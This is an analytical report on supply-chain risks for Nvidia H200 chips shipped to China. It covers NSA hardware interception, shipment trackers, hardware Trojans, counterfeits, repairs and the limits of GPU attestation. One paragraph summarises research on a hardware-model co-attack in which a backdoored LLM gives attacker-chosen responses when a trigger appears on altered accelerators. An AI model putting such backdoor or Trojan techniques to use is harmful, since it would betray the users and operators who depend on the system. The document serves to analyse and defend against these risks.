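The United States has tampered with hardware in transit, and the best evidence is a leaked NSA document from 2010. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in *No Place to Hide* (2014), from files taken by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The document describes how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to surveillance targets. They took each shipment to a secret location, installed implants that would contact the agency later, repacked the goods and sent them on. Photographs showed people opening a box from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive then complained to President Obama.

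This shows that American intelligence has been able and willing to alter commercial hardware in transit, and that a manufacturer's honest denial isn't enough to rule out tampering. But the agency chose particular targets, and the equipment it altered was built to carry traffic in and out of their networks. An accelerator usually sits deep inside a data centre, so an implant there would need some way to send what it collected past the buyer's other machines. The document is also 16 years old and doesn't cover AI chips.

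The NSA didn't need a tariff or a compulsory test to intercept those shipments. The detour makes access easier, but flying the chips straight from Taiwan wouldn't eliminate the risk of interception.

In August 2025, two weeks after the H20 summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Its sources, again anonymous, described trackers in the packaging and, in some cases, inside servers from Dell and Super Micro.

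If those sources are correct, Beijing was therefore partly right to suspect that America tracks AI hardware. However, the trackers were separate devices, and none of the sources described a change to an accelerator. Resellers had reportedly found and removed some of the trackers, which suggests that a careful buyer could do the same. The authorities were also targeting suspected smugglers, whereas the buyer of a licensed H200 has already told them where it is going. A Chinese official could fairly answer that anyone able to hide a tracker in a server could hide something worse, but it is still a guess that anyone has used such access to alter a chip.

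The rest of Beijing's evidence comes from American proposals for location checks, which the CAC itself relied on. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a means of detecting diversion. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who backed it, said the technical tools already existed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features", as quoted by Geopolitechs.

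The word "existing" gives the CAC some support, because it implies that current chips could already help someone work out where they are. But if Nvidia's chips were already reporting their positions to Washington, Congress would have little reason to demand it. The proposals are better evidence about future chips than about the H20 or the H200. They give Beijing a reason to expect that later models will contain something it doesn't want.

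Together these precedents justify caution, and governments seldom wait for stronger evidence before acting. In 2019 Washington acted against the Chinese company Huawei over fears of backdoors in its equipment, a case Chinese commentators quickly recalled during the H20 dispute. A state that buys critical equipment from a rival will usually consider what the rival could do with it, because it may discover actual interference too late.

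Nobody has publicly shown an H20 with a hidden transmitter or an extra component, which is decent evidence against crude and widespread tampering. China had bought large numbers of H20s before the April 2025 ban, so its experts had plenty to examine, and after the summons the government would have gained a great deal by displaying an altered one. The lack of a public example is much weaker evidence against a dormant circuit in the silicon, which experts could easily miss, or against a few altered machines in a large shipment. An intelligence service that found either might also prefer to keep quiet and study it.

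### Is security a pretext for protecting Chinese chipmakers?

Senior American officials have suggested that China's real concern is its own industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators this in April 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence. Both men were defending the decision to sell, so they had reason to play down any fear that American hardware was unsafe.

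American officials had also given Beijing an industrial reason to refuse the H20. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly called the chip outdated and argued that selling it would slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply afterwards. Beijing could have turned it down to help Huawei, even without suspecting a backdoor.

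China's guidance to companies in August 2025 fits a real security concern better than pure protectionism. Officials discouraged a range of firms from using Nvidia's H20 chip but objected most strongly to its use in government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A purely protectionist policy would have focused on the large internet companies, which buy far more accelerators.

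Beijing's later decision to admit some H200s is the best available test of its motives. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Beijing gave the instruction to keep most of the chips outside the mainland because it wanted to support domestic chipmakers. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. It also reported that officials would allow the H200 for training AI models but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models), according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

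A quota is a poor defence against spying, since a few altered machines could be enough. ByteDance and Tencent, which received the first batches, hold data on hundreds of millions of people. If Beijing seriously believed that the chips were leaking data, it would be strange to let those two companies install any. Sending the rest to Hong Kong wouldn't help much either, because mainland engineers would still run their data through the suspect chips.

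A quota would protect Chinese manufacturers by leaving them most of the market. It would also limit the damage from a remote shutdown or a new American ban, which grows as a country relies on more of the chips. The preference for Chinese chips in inference could likewise reflect either protectionism or security concerns. An interruption to inference would take down services that people are using, while an interrupted training run can usually resume from a saved copy. But protectionism could lead to the same preference, because Chinese processors are more competitive at inference than at training.

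Beijing's actions are therefore strong evidence against the idea that it fears every H200 is already being used to spy. They don't show whether it is motivated by protectionism or by worries about dependence and shutdown, and officials may not separate these motives either. A strong domestic chip industry is the goal of protectionism and also the usual remedy for those worries.

Beijing's response to another large order could help distinguish between these motives. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Beijing admits them all, neither general distrust of Nvidia's designs nor simple protectionism would explain its policy well. Distrust of the detour through the United States would fit better, because these cards presumably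 don't need the pre-export test. AsiaOne does not report whether Beijing has approved the order.

The size of the backlog is also uncertain. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports two figures that are hard to reconcile. Two anonymous sources said in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports. Later that month, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for about $4,000, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Nvidia or its distributors may still own much of the stock, or the estimate of 600,000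 may be far too high.

Kress gave no reason for Nvidia's halt in shipments to China, so the halt is not evidence for any of the Chinese motives.

Chinese buyers seem much less worried than their government. By the end of October a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of the sources in AsiaOne. Authorised supply was tight, so buyers had turned to intermediaries and indirect routes, and they often could not check the history of the machines they bought. If Beijing is holding back licensed chips partly because it fears tampering, it is also pushing some companies towards hardware that more strangers could have opened.

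## Where could a chip be altered or swapped on the way?

How an attacker can alter or swap a chip depends mainly on how finished it is. Until TSMC has printed the circuits, an attacker with the right access can change what the processor does. After that, an attacker has to change the firmware, add a part to the board or swap the whole unit. The stop in the United States comes after the circuits are printed, so it adds only those three risks. A hidden circuit would have to be added earlier, and it would reach China just as easily on a direct flight from Taiwan.

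Tampering late in the supply chain makes shallower changes to the hardware, but it is easier to target at a particular buyer. The buyer may not be known while a die is still on the wafer, whereas anyone who opens a crate addressed to Tencent knows who the machine is for.

The table follows a unit from design to data centre. Published research supports the rows on design, fabrication, boards and firmware. The other rows are mostly inferences from how the hardware is built and handled, because there is little public evidence about who can reach an H200 in a packaging plant, a warehouse or the testing laboratory.

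| Stage | Who has access | Possible change and its effect | Difficulty and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia's engineers; suppliers of circuit blocks and design software | Almost any function, including shutdown, leaks or location reports | Easy for the designer, harder for a supplier; every chip has it, so no clean one exists for comparison |
| Masks and fabrication | TSMC and any outside mask-maker | Small circuit changes that weaken encryption, hand over control or cause early failure | Very hard; almost invisible |
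| Packaging with HBM | TSMC and the memory makers | An extra die or altered memory that corrupts or leaks data | Hard; an extra die has a shape that imaging can find |
| Module and board assembly | Contract manufacturers and server makers | An added or replaced part that disables the machine or lets an outsider in | Moderate; leaves a physical part |
| Firmware loading | The same companies, then anyone with administrator access | Code that slows, disables, misreports or leaks | Depends on the signature checks; no physical mark |
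| Transit and storage | Freight, warehouse and customs staff | A swapped unit, an added part or a tracker | Easy to moderate; disturbed seals, wrong serial numbers |
| US laboratory | Laboratory staff | The same, plus firmware changes on machines they switch on | Easy access; an opened box looks normal |
| Onward shipment | Freight companies, customs and distributors | The same as in transit, plus used units sold as new | Easy; signs of wear, wrong serial numbers |
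| Installation and repair | Server makers, contractors and the buyer's staff | New firmware or replacement parts | Easy for an insider; perhaps a maintenance record |

### Hidden changes to the circuits

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a circuit. It usually has a trigger, which is a rare condition such as an unusual sequence of operations, and a payload, which is the harm that follows. Ordinary tests seldom expose a Trojan because the tester would have to produce the trigger condition by chance.

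A hardware Trojan is easiest to add at the design stage. Engineers describe the circuit in code, so an attacker among them can add nearly anything. In one early example, researchers built a processor with a Trojan that gave an outsider complete control when a particular network message arrived. For the H200, the attacker at this stage would have to be Nvidia, a rogue employee or a company that supplies Nvidia with ready-made circuit blocks or design software.

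*FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrates the risk from design software with a Trojan inserted while a program automatically turned a neural network into an accelerator design. No check in the design process caught the Trojan, which made the network less accurate on a real circuit board but left its speed close to normal. A laboratory that measured only speed would miss this kind of tampering. The experiment used a small reprogrammable chip, so it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to get something past Nvidia's engineers.

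A foundry has much less freedom to alter a chip. It receives the finished layout, a geometric map of the circuit, without the engineers' explanation of what each part does. It can't enlarge the chip or move existing parts without someone noticing. Two well-known papers showed that a foundry could still do serious damage.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, altered a chip design without adding any transistors or wires. Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. The researchers changed the dopants in a few transistors so that those parts of the circuit always gave the same output. The wiring looked the same as before, so even a detailed optical comparison with an unaltered chip could miss the change.

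Their main target was a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers to make encryption keys. The original generator produced 128 unpredictable bits at a time, but the altered version produced only n, where the attacker chose n. Its output still passed both the built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests. Someone who knew about the change would need at most 2^n guesses to find a key, instead of 2^128. If n were 32, an ordinary computer could quickly try all 4.3 billion or so possibilities.

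Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, had a processor manufactured with a Trojan built into it. The Trojan could be as small as one gate, a basic logic element made of a few transistors, and it fitted into empty space in a finished layout. A program written to trigger it gave an ordinary user full control of the processor, but a varied set of normal test programs did not trigger it.

The processor in that experiment was the OR1200, a small open-source design. An H200 has tens of billions of transistors and its design is not public, so finding the right wire would be far harder. The attacker would also have to get the triggering program onto the chip, which is difficult in a private data centre but much easier in a cloud service, where customers run their own code.

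A newer paper, *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), proposes a way for a foundry or circuit supplier to make an AI chip's multiply-accumulate units wear out early, so that errors appear only after factory testing. The speed of these units determines the chip's TPP, and they would presumably still work properly in the American laboratory. Becker and colleagues had doubts about earlier Trojans of this kind because nobody can predict exactly when an ageing chip will fail and the attack can do little except break things.

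Some attackers may only want to sabotage an AI system. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, argue that attackers increasingly try to slow AI systems down or corrupt their output rather than take control of a network. A Trojan that corrupts results doesn't need to send data out of the building, so it avoids one of the main obstacles to spying through an accelerator.

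*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor split between a language model and the accelerator that runs it. The altered model behaves normally on trusted hardware, but on the altered accelerator a secret trigger makes it give a response the attacker chose. The attack worked up to 99.5% of the time when the trigger was in the user's prompt. The trigger could also be text the model itself produced, so screening prompts would not be enough. An earlier paper, *HAMLOCK* (2025), described an attack on image classifiers that was split in the same way.

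Both papers assume a supplier of specialised hardware for small devices. In the language-model attack, that supplier also knows which model the customer will run and can edit it, alone or with an accomplice. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC is normally in that position, because a company like ByteDance loads its own models onto the H200 and changes them often. An attacker who altered the chip would also need access to the model's files. The attack is a real concern for companies that buy a model and a custom accelerator from the same supplier, but it is weak evidence of the risk to the H200.

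Researchers created all of these Trojans themselves. Becker and colleagues knew of no reported case in practice when they wrote, and the later work shows what is possible but doesn't document any real attacks.

An early change affects many chips, which is also a reason not to make one. TSMC prints the same pattern on every wafer made with a given set of masks, and American companies use the H200 too. An American agency that persuaded someone to alter the masks could weaken its own country's data centres, and would have to hope that nobody else found the trigger. Separate masks for China would avoid this, but more people would have to know about them.

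### Packages and boards

Packaging is the last stage at which someone could plausibly put extra silicon right beside the processor, because once the package is complete, the connections between the die and the memory are too fine for ordinary repair tools. Memory makers could also tamper with the hardware, since the processor's working data passes through their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks. An altered stack could in theory corrupt that data or be triggered by a particular pattern in it. There seems to be little public research on this kind of attack, which would require a company able to make advanced memory, or an accomplice inside one.

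Boards are much easier to alter, and the best-known allegation of hardware tampering is about them. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had arranged for spy chips the size of a grain of rice to be put on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. It said Amazon and Apple had found them. Fortune (2018) reported that when the companies objected, Bloomberg replied that 17 sources, including government officials and company insiders, had confirmed the manipulation.

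The denials were unusually specific. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company had searched its emails and its data-centre, financial and shipping records and concluded, "This did not happen" (Data Center Knowledge, *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*). The head of security at Amazon's cloud business said it had never found modified hardware. 9to5Mac (2021) reports that Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware expert Bloomberg's reporters had presented as supporting their account, said he had told them it made no sense.

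Supermicro then hired an investigations firm, which the data-centre trade publication DCD identifies as Nardello & Co. According to a customer letter from Supermicro (2018), the firm tested a sample of boards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. This is useful evidence against widespread tampering, but weaker evidence against a handful of altered boards, because the firm tested only a sample and was hired by the company under suspicion.

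Bloomberg returned to the story in February 2021 with a longer history of alleged Chinese interference. This time it named a source, Mike Quinn, a security executive who said US Air Force officials had told him about chips added to Supermicro boards. The article persuaded the American security expert Bruce Schneier, who had dismissed the 2018 report because nobody had produced even a photograph of a chip. He wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), "I seem to have been wrong."

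Many of Quinn's readers disagreed, and they had a point, because he was describing a briefing and had not examined the chip himself. One reader suggested that a warning about malicious firmware, which is stored on a chip, had become a story about a malicious chip as people repeated it. According to Supermicro (2021), the NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the incident had happened.

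Nobody appears to have publicly shown one of the chips in the eight years since the first article. American prosecutors announced the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, in March 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that the charges concern smuggling, not implants. The allegation remains unproven, and it looks unlikely that large numbers of boards were altered.

Bloomberg alleged that an implant had been attached to the management controller of Supermicro servers. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* explains that the controller is a sensible target because it can install an operating system over the network. *Modchips of the State*, a talk by the researcher Trammell Hudson, showed that such an implant could work, though Hudson stressed that he didn't know whether Bloomberg's story was true.

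Adding a part doesn't require a factory. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins altered a Cisco firewall with a $150 soldering tool, a $40 microscope and chips that cost about $2, according to *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019). Elkins said the change would give a remote attacker deep control and that most administrators probably wouldn't notice it.

Elkins's demonstration is more relevant to the H200 than the Supermicro story. Putting implants on one customer's boards during manufacture would require a separate board design and different instructions for the assembly machines, and many factory workers could find out. Adding an implant to a finished board takes a soldering tool and far less help. A targeted implant is therefore easier to add after assembly, when the shipping label also shows who the customer is. If only accelerator modules pass through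 the United States, however, the management controller won't be there to attack.

### Firmware

Tampering with firmware combines the advantages of early and late interference, because firmware can affect how the whole machine behaves and an attacker can change it on a single chosen unit. The NSA has used this approach. Schneier's *JETPLOW* describes an implant from the agency's leaked catalogue that was stored in the firmware of Cisco firewalls and altered the operating system each time the device started.

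The main defence is a digital signature, which lets the hardware reject firmware that its maker has not approved. This defence can fail if the code that checks the signature is flawed. In January 2025 Supermicro disclosed a flaw that let an attacker install altered firmware on the management controllers of some servers. Nvidia originally found the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2025). The security company Binarly bypassed the first fix and then the second.

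*Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of updates to close the gap. The final updates worked, but the company had not replaced its signing keys on the two products that Binarly checked.

These flaws in Supermicro's controllers show that a server can have a weak point outside its Nvidia accelerators, though they don't show that anyone could load altered firmware onto an H200. A buyer who receives finished servers has to worry about the firmware on every component, and any company that held the machine before delivery had a chance to change that firmware.

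### What the American stop adds

Redesigning an H200's circuits in a warehouse or testing laboratory would be impractical. The transistors lie beneath many layers of microscopic wiring, and the die is sealed in a package with its memory. Specialists can cut or join individual wires with a focused beam of ions, as chipmakers do to debug prototypes. But they would have to open the package and work on one chip at a time, and they might destroy it. They also could not add a circuit of any significant size this way.

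Many chips also contain fuses that the maker can blow after fabrication to disable part of the chip or fix a setting. Someone with the maker's tools might use them to weaken a chip permanently, but fuses only select among functions the designer already included.

The only practical way to introduce altered silicon at the stopover is to swap in chips altered earlier. No American factory can make the H200, so those chips would probably have to come from TSMC's production in Taiwan. The attacker would then need people both in Taiwan and at the stopover, but could send the altered chips only to chosen buyers, which is hard to arrange from the foundry alone.

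Swapping a chip, adding a part or changing the firmware is much simpler. The detour provides more opportunities for all three because it adds a flight, a customs clearance, time in storage and a stop at the laboratory. Laboratory staff have a good reason to unpack a module, mount it on a server board and switch it on, whereas a freight worker who did that would have to hide it. An opened box or a recent firmware update would therefore look routine at the laboratory.

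If the laboratory tests only a sample, testing can explain opened packaging for only a small part of the shipment. The rest should arrive with the factory packaging undisturbed, so an opened box among them would be suspicious. But the January rule doesn't require the laboratory to record which units it opened, and without that list a buyer can't tell a tested unit from one that somebody opened for another reason.

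Shipping directly from Taiwan would remove these opportunities, but agencies can also intercept hardware on ordinary delivery routes, as the NSA did with Cisco equipment. It is therefore hard to judge how much extra risk the detour creates. An agency that could recruit someone at the laboratory could perhaps recruit someone at an airport instead, though it would have less time with the hardware and no innocent explanation for opening it.

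More people handle the hardware after it leaves America. Units may wait in a Hong Kong warehouse, pass through a distributor and go to a server maker, which adds its own parts and firmware. The buyer's contractors then install the machines, and administrators update them for years. Interference at these stages would more likely come from a dishonest trader or employee than from an American agency, although an agency could bribe one of them.

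### Fakes, used parts and repairs

Fraud is far better documented than sabotage. The clearest examples involve the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that also sells well to people who run AI models. A repair technician who received four found that three contained older RTX 3000-series processors, according to TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*. The forgers had removed the original markings and engraved new ones with a laser.

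Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes another card, which deceived an experienced repairer for a while. Somebody had ground down the processor and memory chips and engraved them with the correct logos and part numbers. Under a microscope, the repairer saw a disturbed solder pad, faint streaks from cleaning and scraped surfaces on the memory chips. The card didn't work at all. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports a cruder case in which the processor die was a piece of plastic.

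Engineers at a large data centre would notice fakes like these when they first switched them on, because the processor would be dead or much weaker than expected. Sellers rely on individual buyers who can't easily test the card or get their money back. Professional supply chains are also vulnerable. Becker and colleagues cite the chip broker VisionTech, which faced charges in 2010 of selling fake chips, many of them destined for systems such as train brakes, fighter-jet radar and missile control.

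A genuine chip with undisclosed earlier use or repairs is a more realistic problem for someone buying H200s. China has a busy repair trade in Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. About a dozen firms were offering repairs in July 2025, mostly for smuggled H100s and older A100s. One repaired up to 500 chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Some of the chips had been running around the clock for years, and industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

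Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found that repairers in China salvage processors from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. One person told its reporters that it wasn't hard to remove a processor and give it new solder balls, the tiny metal beads that connect it to a board. The memory upgrade works on cards whose memory chips sit separately on the board, but it wouldn't work on an H200, whose memory is inside the same package as the processor. Moving the whole package to another board is more plausible, and workshops like these have the basic skills to do it.

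The profit from passing off a repaired chip as new could be large. The firm with the 256-server test room charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per repair. In late October, a server with eight H200s was priced at more than 6 million yuan, or about 750,000 yuan per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the machine. A repair at those rates would cost less than 3% of that.

Public examples involving data-centre chips are scarce, perhaps because large buyers settle such disputes privately. In *GPU authenticity*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of second-hand H100 PCIe cards reports that they showed up as the SXM version, which doesn't fit a PCIe slot. The cards also had unfamiliar warranty stickers over one of the screws but otherwise looked fine.

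Someone may have moved SXM processors onto PCIe boards or loaded the wrong firmware during a repair, but a spy who had opened the cards might have left much the same signs. Similarly, a buyer who finds a disturbed seal or fresh solder on an H200 can tell that somebody has worked on the unit, but not why.

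## Can a chip prove its own identity?

An H200 can prove electronically that its die is genuine and that it is running firmware Nvidia signed. It does this through attestation, in which a device produces a signed statement about its identity and firmware for another party to check. Attestation protects well against counterfeiters and most of the people who handle a chip on its way to China. It does little for a buyer who distrusts Nvidia or the American government, because Nvidia supplies the keys, the firmware and the values the buyer checks the firmware against.

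### How attestation works on an H200

Digital signatures use two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to its owner.

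The chip exchanges messages with a verifier, a program the buyer runs or an online service the buyer chooses. The messages follow a standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). It has commands for requesting a device's certificates, challenging the device and asking for its measurements. Nvidia (2025) lists these commands for its network products. A measurement is a short number computed from a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Changing even one bit of the firmware or settings gives a completely different number.

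Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on an H100, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H200. Nvidia has published only part of the design, so they pieced together the rest from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's software and messages that they intercepted. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. During manufacture, each die receives a unique private key, the device key, in fuses that nobody can reset. Only one security processor on the chip can read it.
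2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. It then combines a fused secret with measurements of some of that firmware to produce a second private key, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The first is for the attestation key and the second for the device key. The other three belong to Nvidia and lead up to its root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself. The verifier uses its own saved copy of the root, so that a dishonest machine can't supply a false one.
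4. The verifier asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might if someone had stolen a key.
5. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has not used before. The chip returns a report containing that number and 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. Nobody can pass the check by replaying an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
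6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference files for the firmware versions named in the report. It checks the signatures on those files and compares the measurements with the values in them.

The buyer receives a result for each check. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the output also includes the hardware model, a unique identifier and the status of the chip's debug facilities. Engineers use these facilities to look inside a running chip, so a buyer would want them switched off.

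Nvidia's *Attestation* lists a confidential virtual machine as a prerequisite for checking Hopper GPUs, which include the H200. This is an isolated, encrypted environment that keeps a customer's data from whoever operates the server, and it needs an Intel or AMD processor with the right security features. Nvidia has since released software that collects the evidence without this environment, but lists only the newer Blackwell chips as supported. A company with no other use for confidential computing would therefore have to configure it just to check its H200s.

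The models Nvidia designed for China have the same feature. Nvidia lists the firmware that the H20 and the H800, an earlier Chinese version of the H100, need for confidential computing. Chinese operators could presumably have used attestation during the 2025 dispute to confirm that their H20s were genuine, but Chinese regulators had never questioned that.

### What a pass shows

Nvidia's claim that attestation proves the hardware is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware is much easier to defend than the slogan it uses to advertise its attestation services, "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". A forger can engrave an H200's part number on an older processor but can't give that processor a private key with a certificate from Nvidia. The chip shouldn't run altered firmware without a valid signature, and if it did, the firmware's measurements shouldn't match the reference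 values.

A buyer could expect roughly these results:

| What arrives | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An older processor with H200 markings | Fail |
| A genuine H200 with altered firmware | Fail |
| A different genuine H200 from the one the laboratory tested | Pass, with a different identifier |
| A used H200 sold as new | Pass |
| A genuine processor moved to another board | Pass |
| A genuine H200 on a board with an implant | Pass |
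| An H200 with a hidden circuit | Pass |

The identifier could expose a swap between two genuine chips, but only if the buyer knew which identifiers to expect. The January rule does not require the laboratory to record them. Nvidia's list of results does not include the hours a chip has run, so attestation also cannot detect worn chips sold as new.

Attestation checks a certificate that belongs to the die, so it doesn't identify the power circuits, connectors or other parts around it. In *GPU authenticity*, a reply to the owner of the odd second-hand H100 cards recommended attestation to establish, "to a degree of certainty", that the chips were real. The reply added that a processor taken off an SXM module and soldered to a PCIe card would still pass, if someone could get it to work.

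Attestation may not clearly distinguish an H200 from an H100 either, since Nvidia uses the same die design in both. The buyer can tell them apart more easily by checking the memory capacity, which is far larger on the H200.

The check also covers only part of the "driver", the software on the server that controls the GPU, even though one of the two reference files is for the driver. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described changing part of the driver and being surprised that the check still passed. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware stored on the card, the fuse settings and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The rest of the driver runs on the server's main processor, so the buyer has to verify it separately.

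Other components need their own checks. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes a procedure for an eight-GPU Hopper board that covers the GPUs and the switch chips connecting them. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a separate process by which some of the company's network cards can attest. None of these checks would cover the server's management controller, the part that spies had attacked, according to Bloomberg's disputed story.

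Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that hardware vendors give customers ways to be confident that they could detect whether anyone had "meaningfully modified" the hardware in transit. This claim is reasonable for the GPU's own firmware but too broad for a whole server, because someone could add an implant like Elkins's $2 chip to the board without changing anything that the GPU measures.

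A genuine chip can fail the check even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia warns that it can permanently turn off faulty memory channels on certain Hopper GPUs by setting fuses, which changes the measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate. Nvidia makes this repair during diagnostics that come before a customer returns a faulty unit, so a buyer who found it on a chip sold as new would have reason to ask about the chip's history.

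A check can also fail because a reference file is missing. In March 2025 a prospective H200 buyer pointed out in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* that Nvidia's service had no file for one version of the chip's firmware, though it had one for a version that seemed newer. A buyer therefore needs to find out which check failed before accusing anyone.

### Does the buyer have to trust Nvidia?

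A buyer has to trust Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia issues the certificates and signs the firmware. Its *Architecture Overview* also describes Nvidia services that supply reference values, check for revoked certificates and evaluate the evidence remotely.

If the American government compelled Nvidia to put a hidden function into its firmware, Nvidia could sign the new version and publish matching reference values, and every chip running it would pass. The measurements would accurately show that the chip had the firmware Nvidia intended, but the buyer's worry is that Nvidia itself would add a hidden function.

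A hidden circuit is even harder to detect, because the measurements cover firmware and settings, which can't reveal how a foundry arranged the transistors. If someone altered the die before it received its device key, it would still get a genuine certificate.

Buyers can judge the evidence without Nvidia's remote service by running a verifier on their own machines or using another company's, but this only partly reduces their reliance on Nvidia. Intel's service, for example, can examine the evidence locally but still gets the reference values and the certificate status from Nvidia. The IETF, an internet standards body, describes the service that supplies the reference values as public, so buyers can read them. However, these values are the measurements that approved firmware should produce, and a buyer can't work out from a measurement what the firmware does.

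An independent expert would need to examine the firmware, most of which is closed. Even basic facts about the design are hard for outsiders to confirm. Gu and colleagues found that an Nvidia talk attributed attestation to one security processor while the company's patents attributed it to another. They consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the part of the chip that users have to trust anyway.

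Gu and colleagues also scanned an H100's control registers, the small storage locations through which software reads and changes a chip's settings. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them from the server, but 1,042 of about 4 million locations still returned a value. Some have to stay visible so that operators can manage the chip. Nvidia has not published what each one does, and the researchers urged it to explain. They did not report a backdoor, and undocumented registers are poor evidence of one, but a suspicious regulator would probably want the same explanation.

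Security processors with open designs, which anyone can study, could reduce how much a buyer has to take on trust. The H200's security processors are proprietary.

The check also depends on access to Nvidia's servers. A Chinese company could save the reference files in advance, but a saved revocation response doesn't show that a certificate is still valid. If Nvidia or Washington cut off the service, buyers would lose part of the check. Nvidia might also learn something from revocation requests, which normally identify a certificate and arrive from an internet address. Data centre operators who fear tracking may not want to send them, especially since some proposed location checks rely on the same keys.

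Revoking a chip's certificate does not disable the chip, however. The chip should still do ordinary work, which requires no attestation. For confidential work, Gu and colleagues describe the user choosing, after a successful check, whether to put the GPU into its ready state.

The value of attestation therefore depends on whom the buyer suspects. A distributor, a freight worker or a technician at the American laboratory doesn't have Nvidia's signing keys, so a pass is strong evidence that none of them has changed the GPU's firmware. An American intelligence agency might have Nvidia's cooperation, so a pass is very weak evidence that the agency hasn't changed the firmware.

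### Can someone steal the key?

The process also depends on the device key never leaving the chip. Researchers with physical access to hardware have defeated some attestation systems, and vendors generally respond that they did not design those systems to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's protection does not cover such attacks. It covers only basic physical attacks, such as placing a recording device on the connection between the GPU and the server.

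This limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, because the provider would have to open its own hardware to carry out the attack. It is less reassuring for someone whose chips have spent weeks in other people's warehouses. Opening an H200 would still be difficult. Gu and colleagues point out that the layers and dense connections of a modern package create a high risk that probing will destroy the silicon.

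Tee and Happel (2026) are less confident that the keys are safe. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, they argue that someone could extract them with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, both specialised laboratory tools. They cite research on extracting secrets from other hardware but do not demonstrate an attack on an Nvidia key. With an extracted key, an attacker could build a decoy that answered challenges as if it were the original chip. A trader selling used H200s would have no reason to go to that trouble, though a state might.

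### Identity without a stored key

A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns accidental manufacturing differences into a number that identifies the chip. No factory makes two transistors exactly alike, so two copies of the same circuit run at slightly different speeds, and some of their memory cells settle on different values when the power comes on. In the most useful kind of PUF, a tester sends a challenge, and the response depends on both the challenge and the individual chip. A PUF has no stored key to steal, and in principle even the manufacturer couldn't make a second chip with the same responses.

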